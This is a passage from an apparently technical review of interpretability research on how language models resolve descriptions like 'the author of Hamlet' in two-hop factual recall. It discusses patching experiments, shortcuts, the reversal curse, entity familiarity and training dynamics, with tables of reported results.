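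A second experiment comes closer to isolating the inadequate representations. It used 213 questions for which the models knew 86–91% of the second facts. The three models completed 51%, 43% and 45% of the fill-in-the-blank versions correctly from their own knowledge, and 68%, 57% and 58% with a name's state inserted. However, Shi describes this as the same replacement that repaired the fine-tuned models, where the inserted state belonged to a substitute entity, such as a different country. If that was also true here, the higher figures measure answers about the substitute and the lower ones measure answers about the real entity, so some of the difference could come from one set of facts being easier.

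The experiment with authors, in which insertion raised accuracy from 27% to 39%, doesn't have this problem because the inserted state belonged to the true author. Dividing the lower accuracy by the higher gives 69% for the authors and 75–78% for the 213 questions. As a rough estimate, an ordinary description of an entity the model knows is 70–80% as useful to the second hop as the name's state. The true share is lower if the model got some answers right without resolving the description.

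The description's state might contain everything the name's state does, but in a different format. If so, a conversion learned from some authors might work on others. Shi fitted a linear map from description states to name states on half of the authors and applied it to the other half. Accuracy on the second half was 23–27%, no better than without the map. Either the shortfall varies from fact to fact, or the conversion is too complicated for a linear map to learn from these examples.

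An earlier experiment had the same aim but used a cruder substitute for the name's state. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Memory Injections*, worked with two sizes of GPT-2 and prompts such as "The largest coral reef system in the world is located off the coast of". They took the tokens of "The Great Barrier Reef", looked up the direction that makes the model say each one, and added the sum of these directions to the output of an attention layer:

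new attention output = attention output + τ × (sum of the name's token directions)

The experiments covered every layer and injection strengths τ from 1 to 15. On 106 hand-written prompts, injecting the name at the best settings raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 45% in the small model and 68% in the large one, while injecting randomly chosen common words lowered it. Writing the name in the prompt raised the average probability by about 80%, so injection looks like a partial repair.

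Their most quoted figure, a rise of 424%, is harder to interpret. It comes from the small model on automatically generated prompts, where the right answer had an average probability of under 0.1% before the injection. That average was no higher when the name was in the text, so the injection probably wasn't fixing a failure to resolve descriptions.

### The reading window

In Shi's experiment, insertion worked in roughly the first third of the network and then lost its effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, the decline began after layer 10 of 28. The contrast between early and late layers was sharper in a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, after Shi trained it on an invented relation. Insertion at layers 8–16 raised accuracy from 10% to 80%, but accuracy never exceeded 17% with insertion at layer 24 or later.

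The tokens after the description have to get information about the entity through attention, and they do so over a limited range of layers. Shi found the end of this range by preventing all later tokens from attending to the last token of the description from a chosen layer upward. The test used 242–277 questions per model, all of which the model answered correctly without the block. Qwen2.5-7B kept 86% of its correct answers when the block began at layer 22 and 99% when it began at layer 24, so the later tokens had evidently received the necessary information by layer 24. The equivalent layer was 18 in Llama-3-8B and 26 in Qwen3-8B.

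The second hop draws on the description over a range of layers that Shi calls the reading window, which runs from layer 2 to layer 24 in Qwen2.5-7B. A state inserted at layer 15 falls inside the window but helps little, probably because the later tokens have already collected information from the original description and the new state has to compete with it. To work as well as a name, a description therefore has to resolve near the start of the window. Yao, Fang and colleagues first decoded the entity in Qwen2.5-7B at layer 4 or 5 on average, which would be early enough.

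The same test shows that the models can reach the answer without relying on the last token of the description. When Shi blocked attention to that token from the early layers onward, the models lost only 40–48% of their right answers. For the rest, they may have used the description's other tokens, which were still available, or they may not have needed a representation of the entity.

### Back-patching

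Biran and colleagues tested whether models fail because they resolve the entity too late, without adding anything from outside the prompt. The six models they studied seemed to resolve descriptions in the lower layers and look up the second fact in the upper ones. If a model resolves the entity late, the remaining layers may not hold that second fact. Moving the late state to an earlier layer should then help, because the state can pass through the intervening layers again.

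For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", back-patching works as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save the hidden state at "Imagine" after a later layer, say layer 12.
2. Run the same prompt again, and after an earlier layer, say layer 5, replace the state at "Imagine" with the saved one.
3. Let layers 6 and above process it and generate an answer.

Biran and colleagues did this for questions that the model answered incorrectly even though it got each of the two facts right separately. They tried every combination of a later and an earlier layer, and counted a question as fixed if any combination produced the right answer. They also tried moving the state at the last token of the whole prompt, here "is". The number of layers determines the number of combinations in the table.

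| Model | Layer pairs to choose from | Fixed at the end of the description | Fixed at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | about 500 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | about 780 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | about 500 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | about 3,200 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | about 500 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | about 630 | 63% | 62% |

The highest figure, 66% for Pythia 6.9B, counts a question as corrected if any of about 500 attempts produced the right answer, so it doesn't show that one change to the model would correct two thirds of its errors. If each attempt independently had a 1 in 500 chance of producing the right answer by accident, at least one would succeed for 63% of questions. Real attempts are far from independent, since neighbouring layers have similar states, so accidents would explain less than this, but we can't tell how much less without a control.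 Under the same scoring rule, back-patching kept 100% of the answers that were right to begin with because only one attempt had to leave each answer intact.

Some of the pattern is hard to explain by chance. LLaMA 2 13B had more pairs available than four of the other models but the lowest success rate. Its successes at the end of the description came mostly from saved states in the lower layers, where the description normally resolves, while those at the end of the prompt came from the upper layers, where the answer normally forms.

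A fair test requires choosing the layer pair on one set of questions and measuring its effect on another. Serval (2026) did this with small language models in *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?*, using a state from a different prompt as a control. The gains were small, and the best pair changed between runs. However, the questions were about days of the week, such as which day it will be after two successive shifts. They required no recall of a person or place, so back-patching might do better on descriptions like "the performer of Imagine".

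Biran and colleagues acknowledge that back-patching isn't a practical way to improve answers, because one would have to know the right pair of layers in advance. It still suggests that the entity sometimes arrives too late. The four LLaMA models did slightly better when the moved state came from the end of the prompt rather than the end of the description, so many of their failures may have arisen after the description had resolved.

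Differences in timing between right and wrong answers offer some independent support. When LLaMA 3 8B answered correctly, the entity became decodable at layer 8.9 on average, and important information first left the description at layer 10.2. When it answered incorrectly, information left at layer 7.5 and the entity became decodable only at layer 11.9. In these cases, the model seems to have passed on information from the description before it had resolved the entity. Wrong answers showed this order in three of the six models.

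Part of this difference may come from the method, because one test for important information used different standards for the two groups. When the answer was right, blocking attention had to make it wrong, but when the answer was already wrong, any change in the generated text was enough. The second standard is easier to meet, so the test would tend to detect information leaving at an earlier layer when the answer was wrong.

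### When the entity goes no further

A description can also resolve in time but have too little influence on the token where the model answers. To find the attention heads that carry the described entity to that token, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, searched Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B for heads that matter more when the model has to work out the entity than when the prompt names it. Of the 5,120 heads in each model, 70 in Llama and 42 in Qwen fit this pattern in all five languages they tested.

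They then took questions that a model answered correctly in English but incorrectly in Korean, Chinese, Japanese or Spanish, and doubled the output of these heads. This corrected 37–52% of the errors in Llama and 12–35% in Qwen, depending on the language. Doubling the same number of random heads in the same layers corrected an average of 10% in Llama and 5% in Qwen. Because the models had answered correctly in English, they can't have lacked the facts, and in many of these cases the entity was probably present but contributed too little to the answer. However, Kim and colleagues tested whether the entity could be decoded from a separate group of heads, specific to each language, and not from the 70 and 42 shared heads, which may therefore carry other information as well.

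The random-head result also means that some of back-patching's corrections could be due to chance, since a single arbitrary disturbance corrected 5–10% of these errors and back-patching allows hundreds per question.

### When the answer appears before the entity

The account so far assumes that the model finds the described entity first and then looks up a fact about it. *Layer-Order Inversion* questions that order. The study used questions with two to four hops that GPT-J and Llama 3 8B answered correctly. The researchers used Patchscopes to look for the first described entity at the last token of the name in the prompt, and for the final answer at the last token of the question. The table gives the average layer at which each was first decodable.

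| Model | Hops | First described entity | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 5.4 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

Only in Llama 3 8B on four-hop questions did the answer appear, on average, in an earlier layer than the first described entity. The gap was 1.4 layers, and it shrank to 0.2 or 0.8 when the researchers filtered out the decoded texts least related to the question. On two-hop questions, such as one about the birthplace of the author of *Hamlet*, the entity came before the answer on average in both models, as expected.

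The averages hide a lot of variation. Among the questions for which both entities were decodable in Llama 3 8B, the answer became decodable at an earlier layer than the other entity in 37% of two-hop cases, 46% of three-hop cases and 70% of four-hop cases. If the first layer at which an entity is decodable showed when the model computed it, the model would have computed more than a third of the two-hop answers before the entity they supposedly depended on.

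But the first layer where an answer can be decoded is a poor measure of when the model computed it, because a single accidental hit in a low layer can make the estimate too early. If a common answer, such as the name of a country, had a 1 in 5 chance of turning up by accident at each layer, it would first appear at about layer 5 on average, even if the model computed it at layer 20.

The researchers propose that the two orders coexist. They suggest that the lower layers recall many things that the question's wording makes likely, sometimes including the final answer, and that attention in the upper layers selects among them. If so, the model may combine a hop-by-hop route with a direct association that works like a hunch. They also reinterpret back-patching, suggesting that moving a later state to a lower layer may simply make the answer easier to recall, whether or not the described entity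 had appeared late.

To find out whether the early answer affects the final one, the researchers disturbed hidden states in the lower layers and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, it fell more when they disturbed the last tokens of the question than when they disturbed the named entity, and the effect of disturbing the last tokens grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, disturbing the last tokens had a much smaller effect than disturbing the named entity. The early answer therefore seems to have mattered least in Llama, even though that is the model in which the answer came first on average.

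The study therefore gives good reason not to treat the order of decoding as proof of the order of computation, and it makes it unlikely that models answer every question strictly one hop at a time. It does not show that they skip the described entity in two-hop questions. Interventions are better evidence on that point. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the entity's vector in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the swap took effect at an earlier depth than swapping the answer's vector did, as expected if the model resolves the question step by step.

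### Shortcuts

A model sometimes reaches the right answer through a shortcut, a route that skips the entity described. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) distinguishes two kinds, using a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model that resolves the description gets from Johansson to 1984, and then from 1984 to the United States. But many texts mention both Johansson and the United States, so the model may have learned a direct link between them. It may also complete "hosted in the country of" with "United States" because that is a common ending, regardless of who the question is about.

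Biran and colleagues' screening tested each model with parts of the question missing, and it can err in both directions. It would miss a direct link that works only when the whole question is present. It would also discard a genuine success if a model that answers "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of Imagine is" reached that answer through John Lennon.

The 2024 study therefore looked at training text as well. It began with about 100,000 questions built from facts that are each well known but that people seldom combine in writing. It left out questions where the name in the question gives away the described entity, as "University of Washington" gives away the United States. It then searched 4.8 billion documents from six public collections and removed every question whose named entity and answer appeared in the same document, which left 7,232 questions.

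The remaining filters depended on the model. A question counted only if the model could produce both facts separately. The researchers also applied a version of the screening by Biran and colleagues and excluded answers in which the model wrote out the intermediate step or listed several candidates.

Under these rules, Claude 3.5 Sonnet combined the two facts in 8.4% of cases and GPT-4o in 7.6%. Without the filters, on a similar mix of questions, the average success rate across models was about three times as high. Much of the apparent two-step recall in less careful tests may therefore be something else. But the filters probably also discarded some real successes, because two names can appear in one document without the model having learned a link between them.

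The low overall figures also depend on the mix of questions. In about 96% of the 7,232 questions, the described entity is a year, and on those the two models succeeded only 6–7% of the time. They succeeded much more often with countries (83–85%), but there were only 166 such questions, mostly about the countries where universities are located. A university's name often hints at its country even when it doesn't state it, so the model may identify the country without recalling a specific fact. That would still count as resolving the description, but it is easier than identifying a person's birth year or a play's author.

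The training text for most of these models is secret, and the public documents are only a stand-in for it. But OLMo 7B's developers published all of its training text in order, so the researchers could confirm that the named entity and the answer never appeared together in one training sequence. They found 110 questions for which OLMo could recall both underlying facts at some point in training and was unlikely to be guessing. It answered 13 of them correctly at some stage, and in 12 of those it had learned both facts first.

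## How familiarity with the entity affects resolution

A model can resolve "the author of *Hamlet*" only if it has learned who wrote the play, and models learn much more about some entities than about others. Most experiments on descriptions used entities that the models knew well, so it's unclear how far the results apply to descriptions of obscure people. Few researchers have tested this directly, and most of the evidence comes from questions about single facts.

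### Four kinds of familiarity

Several things could make a description easier to resolve, and people often call all of them popularity:

- how familiar the model is with the describing entity, *Hamlet*
- how familiar it is with the described entity, Shakespeare
- how often the two occur together in the training text
- how often the description itself occurs there, as "the author of *Hamlet*" or something close to it.

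The two entities can differ greatly in familiarity:

| | Familiar described entity | Unfamiliar described entity |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar describing entity | "the author of *Hamlet*" (William Shakespeare) | "Tom Cruise's mother" (Mary Lee Pfeiffer) |
| Unfamiliar describing entity | "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son" (Tom Cruise) | "the author of *Millenium Hall*", a novel from 1762 (Sarah Scott) |

"Tom Cruise's mother" and "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son" rely on the same fact in opposite directions. If a model resolves only one of these descriptions, the reason can't be how often the two names occur together, because that is the same for both. Descriptions of the same person can also differ in how common they are. "The author of *Waverley*" appeared on the title pages of Walter Scott's later novels, but hardly anybody writes "the husband of Charlotte Carpenter", which also describes him.

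Many studies estimate familiarity from Wikipedia page views, because the training text is secret or hard to search. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained their own models, with up to a billion parameters, on English Wikipedia and labelled which entity each name, pronoun or phrase in the text referred to. They tested the models on single facts, such as which television network broadcast a programme. Accuracy tracked the number of passages mentioning both the programme and the network more closely than mentions or page views of either one alone. The models reached only 7% accuracy overall, but 66% on pairs that often occurred together. Larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on pairs that shared at least 100 passages.

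A model needs the same knowledge to name the network that broadcast a programme as to resolve "the network that broadcast the programme". So for descriptions too, how often two entities occur together is probably a better predictor than page views.

Gottesman and colleagues also looked at how the training text referred to the entities. Among pairs of entities that appeared together in more than 1,000 passages, explicit names such as "Donald Trump" were more common for facts the model got right, and mentions like "he" or "the 47th president" were more common for facts it got wrong. This is only a correlation, but a model may learn less from a description of an entity than from its name.

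### Popular and obscure described entities

No study seems to have measured how an entity's popularity affects the way models internally resolve descriptions of it. The closest test is *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026), which collected facts from Wikipedia about entities in technology, tennis and acting, and replaced each entity's name with "the subject". The model read one fact and had to choose which of several other facts was true of the same subject. The wrong options described similar entities, matched for gender and era.

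The popularity score combined page views, references and article length. The popular group came from the top 10% and the obscure group from the bottom 10% of entities with reasonably long articles. The table gives the share of correct choices.

| | Llama-3-8B, answering directly | Qwen3-8B, answering directly | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, popular | 43% | 56% | 96% |
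| Technology, obscure | 47% | 50% | 81% |
| Tennis, popular | 34% | 42% | 88% |
| Tennis, obscure | 40% | 47% | 79% |
| Acting, popular | 33% | 40% | 99% |
| Acting, obscure | 38% | 33% | 62% |

Claude was much more accurate about popular actors than obscure ones, and a control that included the actor's name in the question suggests that much of this gap came from difficulty identifying the subject. For popular actors, Claude was right over 98% of the time with the name, and hiding it barely lowered accuracy. For obscure actors, accuracy fell from 78% with the name to 62% without it.

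However, Claude could reason in writing before it answered. Maharjan and Liu examined examples of such reasoning and found that models wrote out the hidden name and then worked from it. Only the results without written reasoning are evidence about internal resolution, and these show no consistent advantage for popular entities. Llama did better on the obscure entities in all three fields, and Qwen did better on them in tennis. Perhaps these smaller models resolved few descriptions of either popular or obscure entities and relied on other clues.

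A model can also choose the right fact without identifying the subject, because some facts are associated with each other. Maharjan and Liu gave models extra training intended to make them forget particular entities. The models still chose the right fact for obscure entities 60–90% of the time, although the name never appeared in their reasoning. For popular entities, the supposedly forgotten name appeared in over 74% of cases. Popularity thus clearly affects whether a model writes out the name, but its effect on internal resolution is still unknown.

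Cárdenas Piepereit mentions an earlier study in which an entity's frequency affected how well researchers could reconstruct its name from hidden states. The models in that study had read the name itself, so the result doesn't show whether familiarity affects how models resolve descriptions.

The evidence is better on the familiarity of the describing entity. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) grouped questions to Llama 3 8B by the page views of the entity they named. The model answered 5% of questions correctly in the least popular group and 52% in the most popular. Errors that drew on the model's associations with the entity also rose, from 1% to 14%. For *Hamlet*, such an error might be naming another Elizabethan playwright as its author.

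A description is more likely to resolve when the describing entity is familiar, but it is also more likely to resolve to the wrong entity. Among the answers that drew on associations, about one in five was wrong in the most popular group and one in six in the least popular. Familiarity seems mainly to affect how often the model has any relevant associations, not how accurate they are. The named entity's representation was about as strong in these errors as in right answers, so a strong internal signal isn't evidence that the model has the right author.

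### Facts that a model has stored but can't recall

A model that can't say who wrote an obscure novel may never have learned the fact, or may have stored it but be unable to retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to tell these possibilities apart for 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

To test storage, they gave the model the original article up to the missing fact, typically about 100 words. In one test the model had to complete the sentence, and in the other it had to answer a question about the fact. To test recall, they removed the article and asked four questions, two in each direction. A model passed a test if more than half of its gradable answers were right. It counted as having stored the fact if it passed either storage test, but as recalling it only if it passed on all four recall questions.

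Gemini-3-Pro stored 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least viewed fifth. Without written reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored, but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Overall, it recalled about 84% of all the popular facts and 60% of all the rare ones. In about six in seven of its failures on rare facts, it had stored the fact but didn't recall it.

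The scoring exaggerates the importance of recall, because one success was enough to count a fact as stored, while one failed question was enough to count against recall. The article may also have helped the model work out a fact it hadn't stored. But Calderon and colleagues applied the same rules to popular and rare facts, so the rules alone don't explain the 21-point difference in recall. A more serious limitation is that they measured popularity by views of the source page, which could be about the describing entity, the described entity or neither.

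Smaller models are missing many facts. Gemma 3 failed to store 85% of the facts at one billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion. Many of the experiments on descriptions used models between these sizes, so when those models failed to resolve an obscure description, the cause could easily be a missing fact.

Written reasoning helped most with rare facts. It improved Gemini-3-Pro's recall by 20 percentage points for rare facts, compared with 11 for popular ones. In models designed to reason, it recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of those they hadn't stored.

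A model that resolves a description without writing out its reasoning doesn't get this help. If it can recall a fact only after writing several sentences of reasoning, that fact is unlikely to be available at the end of the description. This is an inference, since Calderon and colleagues looked only at the models' answers.

Cárdenas Piepereit examined the hidden states of small models when they failed to name a common object from its description but could match the name to the right description. The experiment measured how similar the states were for a description and its paraphrase. In Phi-3-mini, they were about as similar when naming failed as when it succeeded. In SmolLM2, they were less similar when naming failed, but the difference didn't hold up under further checks. The result for Qwen2-0.5B was inconclusive. A model may therefore process a description consistently and still fail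 to produce the name, but an experiment on common objects is weak evidence about people and books.

### Tom Cruise's mother and Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son

Calderon and colleagues also compared direct and reverse questions about facts. A direct question might ask where Oasis played its first gig, while the reverse asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To answer the reverse question, the model has to resolve a description of Oasis. Of the facts it had stored, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse.

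Berglund and colleagues named this problem the reversal curse in 2023. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) recounts how Berglund's team fine-tuned models on invented statements, including some that went from a name to a description. The models often failed to infer the same facts in the opposite order. A model that had read only "Shakespeare is the author of *Hamlet*" might be unable to get from "the author of *Hamlet*" to Shakespeare.

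Calderon and colleagues argue that models store the link in both directions but can't always recall it. When they made the questions multiple choice, the reverse questions were no harder than the direct ones, and nine of the 13 models did better on them. However, multiple choice gives the model the name it would otherwise have to find. If "Oasis" is one of the options, the model can recall where Oasis first played and check whether it was the Boardwalk. It could do this even if it had stored the link in only one direction, so the result doesn't show that the model can find the band from the description alone.

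He and colleagues tested whether the direction matters more when one entity is much more familiar than the other. They used OLMo 2 models because the public training text let them estimate how often each entity appeared. They chose relations that hold equally in both directions, such as marriage, and asked about each pair in both orders. The table shows how often the 32-billion-parameter model recognized a marriage when one spouse had at least 100,000 mentions.

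| Mentions of the other spouse | More familiar name first | Less familiar name first |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 71% | 45% |
| 1,000–10,000 | 77% | 59% |
| 10,000–100,000 | 75% | 66% |

When both spouses had at least 100,000 mentions, the model recognized 67% of marriages in either order. The pattern was weaker for siblings, with a gap of 11 points in the rarest group. For places that border each other, the gap in that group was under one point. In one example, the 13-billion-parameter model accepted that Diego Maradona had a sibling named Raul Maradona, but not that Raul had a sibling named Diego.

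He and colleagues suggest that familiar entities appear more often as the subject of a sentence, and so come before less familiar ones. The model would then be trained more often to predict the unfamiliar name from the familiar one than the reverse. This would explain why results can differ between the two directions even when the number of times the two names occur together is fixed.

However, the experiment tested recognition, since every question contained both names. The rates also cover only true statements, so a tendency to say "yes" when a familiar name comes first could produce a similar pattern. Such a tendency would matter more because the model got credit for agreeing with any of up to 36 combinations of alternative names.

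If the result carries over to descriptions, a model should resolve "Tom Cruise's mother" to Mary Lee Pfeiffer more reliably than "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son" to Tom Cruise, even though Cruise is much more familiar. The second hop would favour the opposite direction, because the model knows many facts about Cruise and probably very few about his mother. An experiment that measures only final answers could therefore find no effect of familiarity because two large effects cancelled out.

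### Features for known and unknown names

A model can have features that indicate whether an entity is familiar, separately from any particular fact about that entity. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such features in the two- and nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a hidden state down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

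They counted a basketball player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then gave each feature a score for known entities:

score = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

For unknown entities, the subtraction was reversed. The best features worked across all four entity types. One responded to the film *12 Angry Men* and another to the nonexistent *20 Angry Men*. In the smaller model, the separation between known and unknown entities was clearest from about layer 9 of 26.

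These features affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-entity feature in the chat version of the smaller model, the model refused to answer nearly every question, even one about where LeBron James was born. Strengthening this feature also made the attention heads that normally retrieve facts attend less to the name, while strengthening the known-entity feature made them attend more. In the refusal experiment, the added vector was about twice as large as the hidden state itself, so the result is better evidence of what the feature can do than of how much it normally contributes.

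Ferrando and colleagues tested names but not descriptions. In a description, the known-entity and unknown-entity features would probably respond to the describing entity, whose name is in the text. At the end of "the son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer", the unknown-entity feature could make later tokens attend less to the position where the model would represent Tom Cruise. At the end of "the mother of Tom Cruise", the known-entity feature could make the model more likely to answer a question about Cruise's mother even though it knows little about her, perhaps with a fact about Cruise. If so, the familiarity of the describing entity would affect whether later layers use the representation as well as whether it forms.

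Entity cells, the single neurons that can give access to facts about one entity in Qwen2.5-7B, may also be more common for familiar entities. Yona and colleagues report their clearest results for popular entities, but they chose all 200 of their entities for popularity and don't compare more popular entities with less popular ones. Fame alone doesn't seem to be enough. The cells for T. S. Eliot, Bertrand Russell and Nebraska passed the suppression test, while those for George Washington, Muhammad Ali, Mark Twain and Chicago did not. Cells passed for 26 of 48 people (54%) and 56 of 82 places (68%). Some may have failed only because the search found the wrong neuron.

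### Knowing both facts may not be enough

Even a model that can recall both facts may need training to combine them. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) tested this by training small GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. The biographies gave single facts, such as a person's birthday and closest friend.

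For some of these people, the exposed group, the training text also included statements that combined two facts, such as the birthday of somebody's friend. The others, the held-out group, appeared only in the single-fact biographies. People in each group had friends only within that group, so the combined statements never involved a held-out person, even as the unnamed friend. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions about three quarters of the exposed people and tested them on everyone else.

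| Combined statements in the training text | Single facts, held-out people | Two-hop questions, exposed people | Two-hop questions, held-out people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 1% | 1% |
| Friend named | 89% | 2% | 2% |
| Friend not named | 75% | 54% | 1% |
| Both kinds, as sentences and database entries | 82% | 76% | 1% |

The models recalled most single facts about the held-out people but almost never combined them. The groups differed mainly in whether descriptions such as "Zinedine's closest friend" had appeared in combined statements, rather than in how well the models had learned about the people. A Llama-style model gave similar results, scoring 78% for exposed people and 1% for held-out people in its best condition. In the experiments without combined statements, larger models did no better.

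The results for exposed people may not show resolution either. If the training text gives the birthday of Zinedine's friend without naming the friend, the model can store the date as another fact about Zinedine, and could then answer the question without representing the friend. Karmim and colleagues likewise suspect that the models learned associations about particular people instead of a general way to combine facts. Because the researchers measured only answers, they can't tell whether the hidden states lacked representations of held-out people's friends or contained representations that the models couldn't use.

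Natural training text may also provide practice that these biographies lacked, because related facts often appear close together. OLMo 7B answered some two-hop questions even though the named entity and the answer had never appeared together in one training sequence, but it may have read other combined statements about the same entities. The synthetic experiment shows that a model can recall two facts separately and still fail to combine them, but it provides little evidence about how much practice a model trained on ordinary text needs.

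### Guesses and the choice of entities

A model may also name a familiar entity simply because it tends to guess familiar names. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), models answered multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was "none of the above". They chose that answer 11% of the time and the most popular entity 34% of the time. Across all the study's question types, average confidence was similar for popular and unpopular choices (0.54–0.59), but accuracy fell from 45% for the least popular choices to 3% for the most popular. The exact figures depend on which wrong options the researchers included.

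Suppose a model resolves 40% of descriptions of both familiar and unfamiliar people. If it also guesses the right name for 10% of the remaining familiar people but none of the unfamiliar ones, it will name 46% of the familiar people and 40% of the unfamiliar ones. The difference would look like better resolution, but it would come entirely from guessing.

The same bias could affect attempts to decode the entity with Patchscopes, especially when researchers generate thousands of texts for each question and count any mention as a success. A familiar name is more likely to appear by chance. Yang and colleagues' entity recall score is less susceptible because it compares one name's score after two different descriptions, and a general bias toward that name would raise both scores.

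Models can also guess the described entity when the describing entity is unfamiliar but its name contains clues, as university names often do. To reduce this problem, *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* took the types of question where this was a risk and had GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku guess the described entity from the describing entity's name. It excluded a question if either model guessed correctly. One remaining question involved the International Graduate School of English, which is in South Korea.

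The choice of entities also limits what existing results show. Yang and colleagues built their prompts from well-known entities. Biran and colleagues examined hidden states mainly for questions whose separate facts the model could recall, which leaves out many obscure entities. These choices make sense for studying how resolution works, but the 41–78% rate for decoding the described entity therefore applies to facts the models knew. The rate for a random book and its author is probably lower.

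A better test of familiarity would use pairs like Cruise and Pfeiffer in both directions, and keep only those for which the model can name the described entity when asked directly. Researchers could then compare the effects of the description's hidden state and the name's, as Shi did for authors. To measure guessing, they could replace Pfeiffer with an equally obscure woman and count how often the model still answered "Tom Cruise".

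## How training makes descriptions and names match

Whether a model treats a description of an entity like the entity's name depends on how it learned the facts involved, as well as on how much it has read about the entity. Researchers can study this by training small models on facts they control, or by teaching an already trained model a new fact and testing how it handles descriptions that depend on that fact.

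### When two descriptions become interchangeable

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 2,000 invented entities, each with 20 facts. A prompt gave an entity and one or two relations. A prompt with two relations was like "*Hamlet*, author, birthplace".

The model trained on all 40,000 single facts. It also trained on 273,600 chains of two facts, but the researchers built these chains from only 95% of the facts. The model never saw the other 2,000 facts in a chain. New chains could then combine the two kinds of fact in four ways:

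| First fact seen in training chains | Second fact seen in training chains | Accuracy on new chains |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | about 100% |
| No | Yes | over 80% |
| Yes | No | near zero |
| No | No | near zero |

The model learned the training chains quickly, but at first it only memorized their answers. At that stage, the final answer was already probable in layers where a representation of the described entity had not clearly formed. The model began to answer new chains correctly much later, first those where both facts had appeared in training chains and then those where only the second had.

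To find out what had changed, the researchers tested whether two descriptions of one entity were interchangeable. In terms of the earlier example, the procedure works as follows:

1. Run the model on the single fact "*Macbeth*, author" and save the hidden state at "author" after layer 5.
2. Run it on "*Hamlet*, author, birthplace" and put the saved state in place of the one at "author".
3. Check whether the model still answers "Stratford".

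The model might have stored the answer at the last relation, so the researchers also replaced that relation's state with one from a chain with a different answer. Accuracy dropped when they replaced the entity's state with random noise, which confirmed that the model was using the entity's state.

Early in training the swap usually failed, so the model represented the same entity differently depending on how the prompt described it. Swaps using facts from the training chains began to succeed as accuracy rose on new chains of those facts. Swaps using the other 2,000 facts succeeded later, as the results in the second row of the table improved. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) found a similar sequence. The described entity became decodable while its representations still pointed in scattered directions, and they converged only as the model began to reason across facts.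 A model can therefore meet the first criterion, decodability, well before later layers can treat different descriptions alike.

The swap compares descriptions with each other, not with the name. In the same eight-layer model, the description's state at layer 5 had a cosine similarity of about zero to the name's state at layer 1, meaning the two pointed in unrelated directions. States from different layers often differ in format, so this is weak evidence of a mismatch. But the model starts to process a name at layer 1, and a chain needs similar processing to start from layer 5.

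### Why a well-formed entity can still fail

The last two rows of the table seem odd at first, because the model had learned the second fact and could form a good representation of the described entity. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* attributes these results to the model having learned the second fact in the wrong layers.

When the prompt is "Shakespeare, birthplace", the lower layers find the town, and the upper layers only have to turn a representation of Stratford into the word "Stratford". When the prompt is "*Hamlet*, author, birthplace", the lower layers find Shakespeare, so the upper layers have to find the town. If the fact about his birthplace never appeared in a chain during training, the upper layers haven't been trained to retrieve it.

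Two measurements support the explanation. A linear map from the layer 5 state predicted the last-layer state almost perfectly for single facts but much less accurately for chains. When the researchers stopped the last relation from attending to the earlier token in layers 6–8, accuracy barely fell on single facts but fell almost to zero on chains.

The researchers then trained only the upper layers on the 2,000 neglected facts, feeding in hidden states for the entity and relation instead of words. This substantially improved accuracy in the two failing rows without showing the model any new chains. They also trained a looped version, in which the upper four layers were copies of the lower four, so facts learned in the lower layers were also available in the upper ones. Accuracy reached 97% in the third row and 84% in the fourth, though an appendix gives about 60% for the fourth. The similarity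 between the description's state at layer 5 and the name's at layer 1 rose from zero to 0.81. On chains of real facts from Wikidata, the looped model reached 79% and 66%.

Karmim and colleagues' small models combined facts only for people who had appeared in combined statements, perhaps for the same reason. Large pretrained models are harder to judge because they have many more layers and may store a familiar fact in several of them.

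### The two-hop curse

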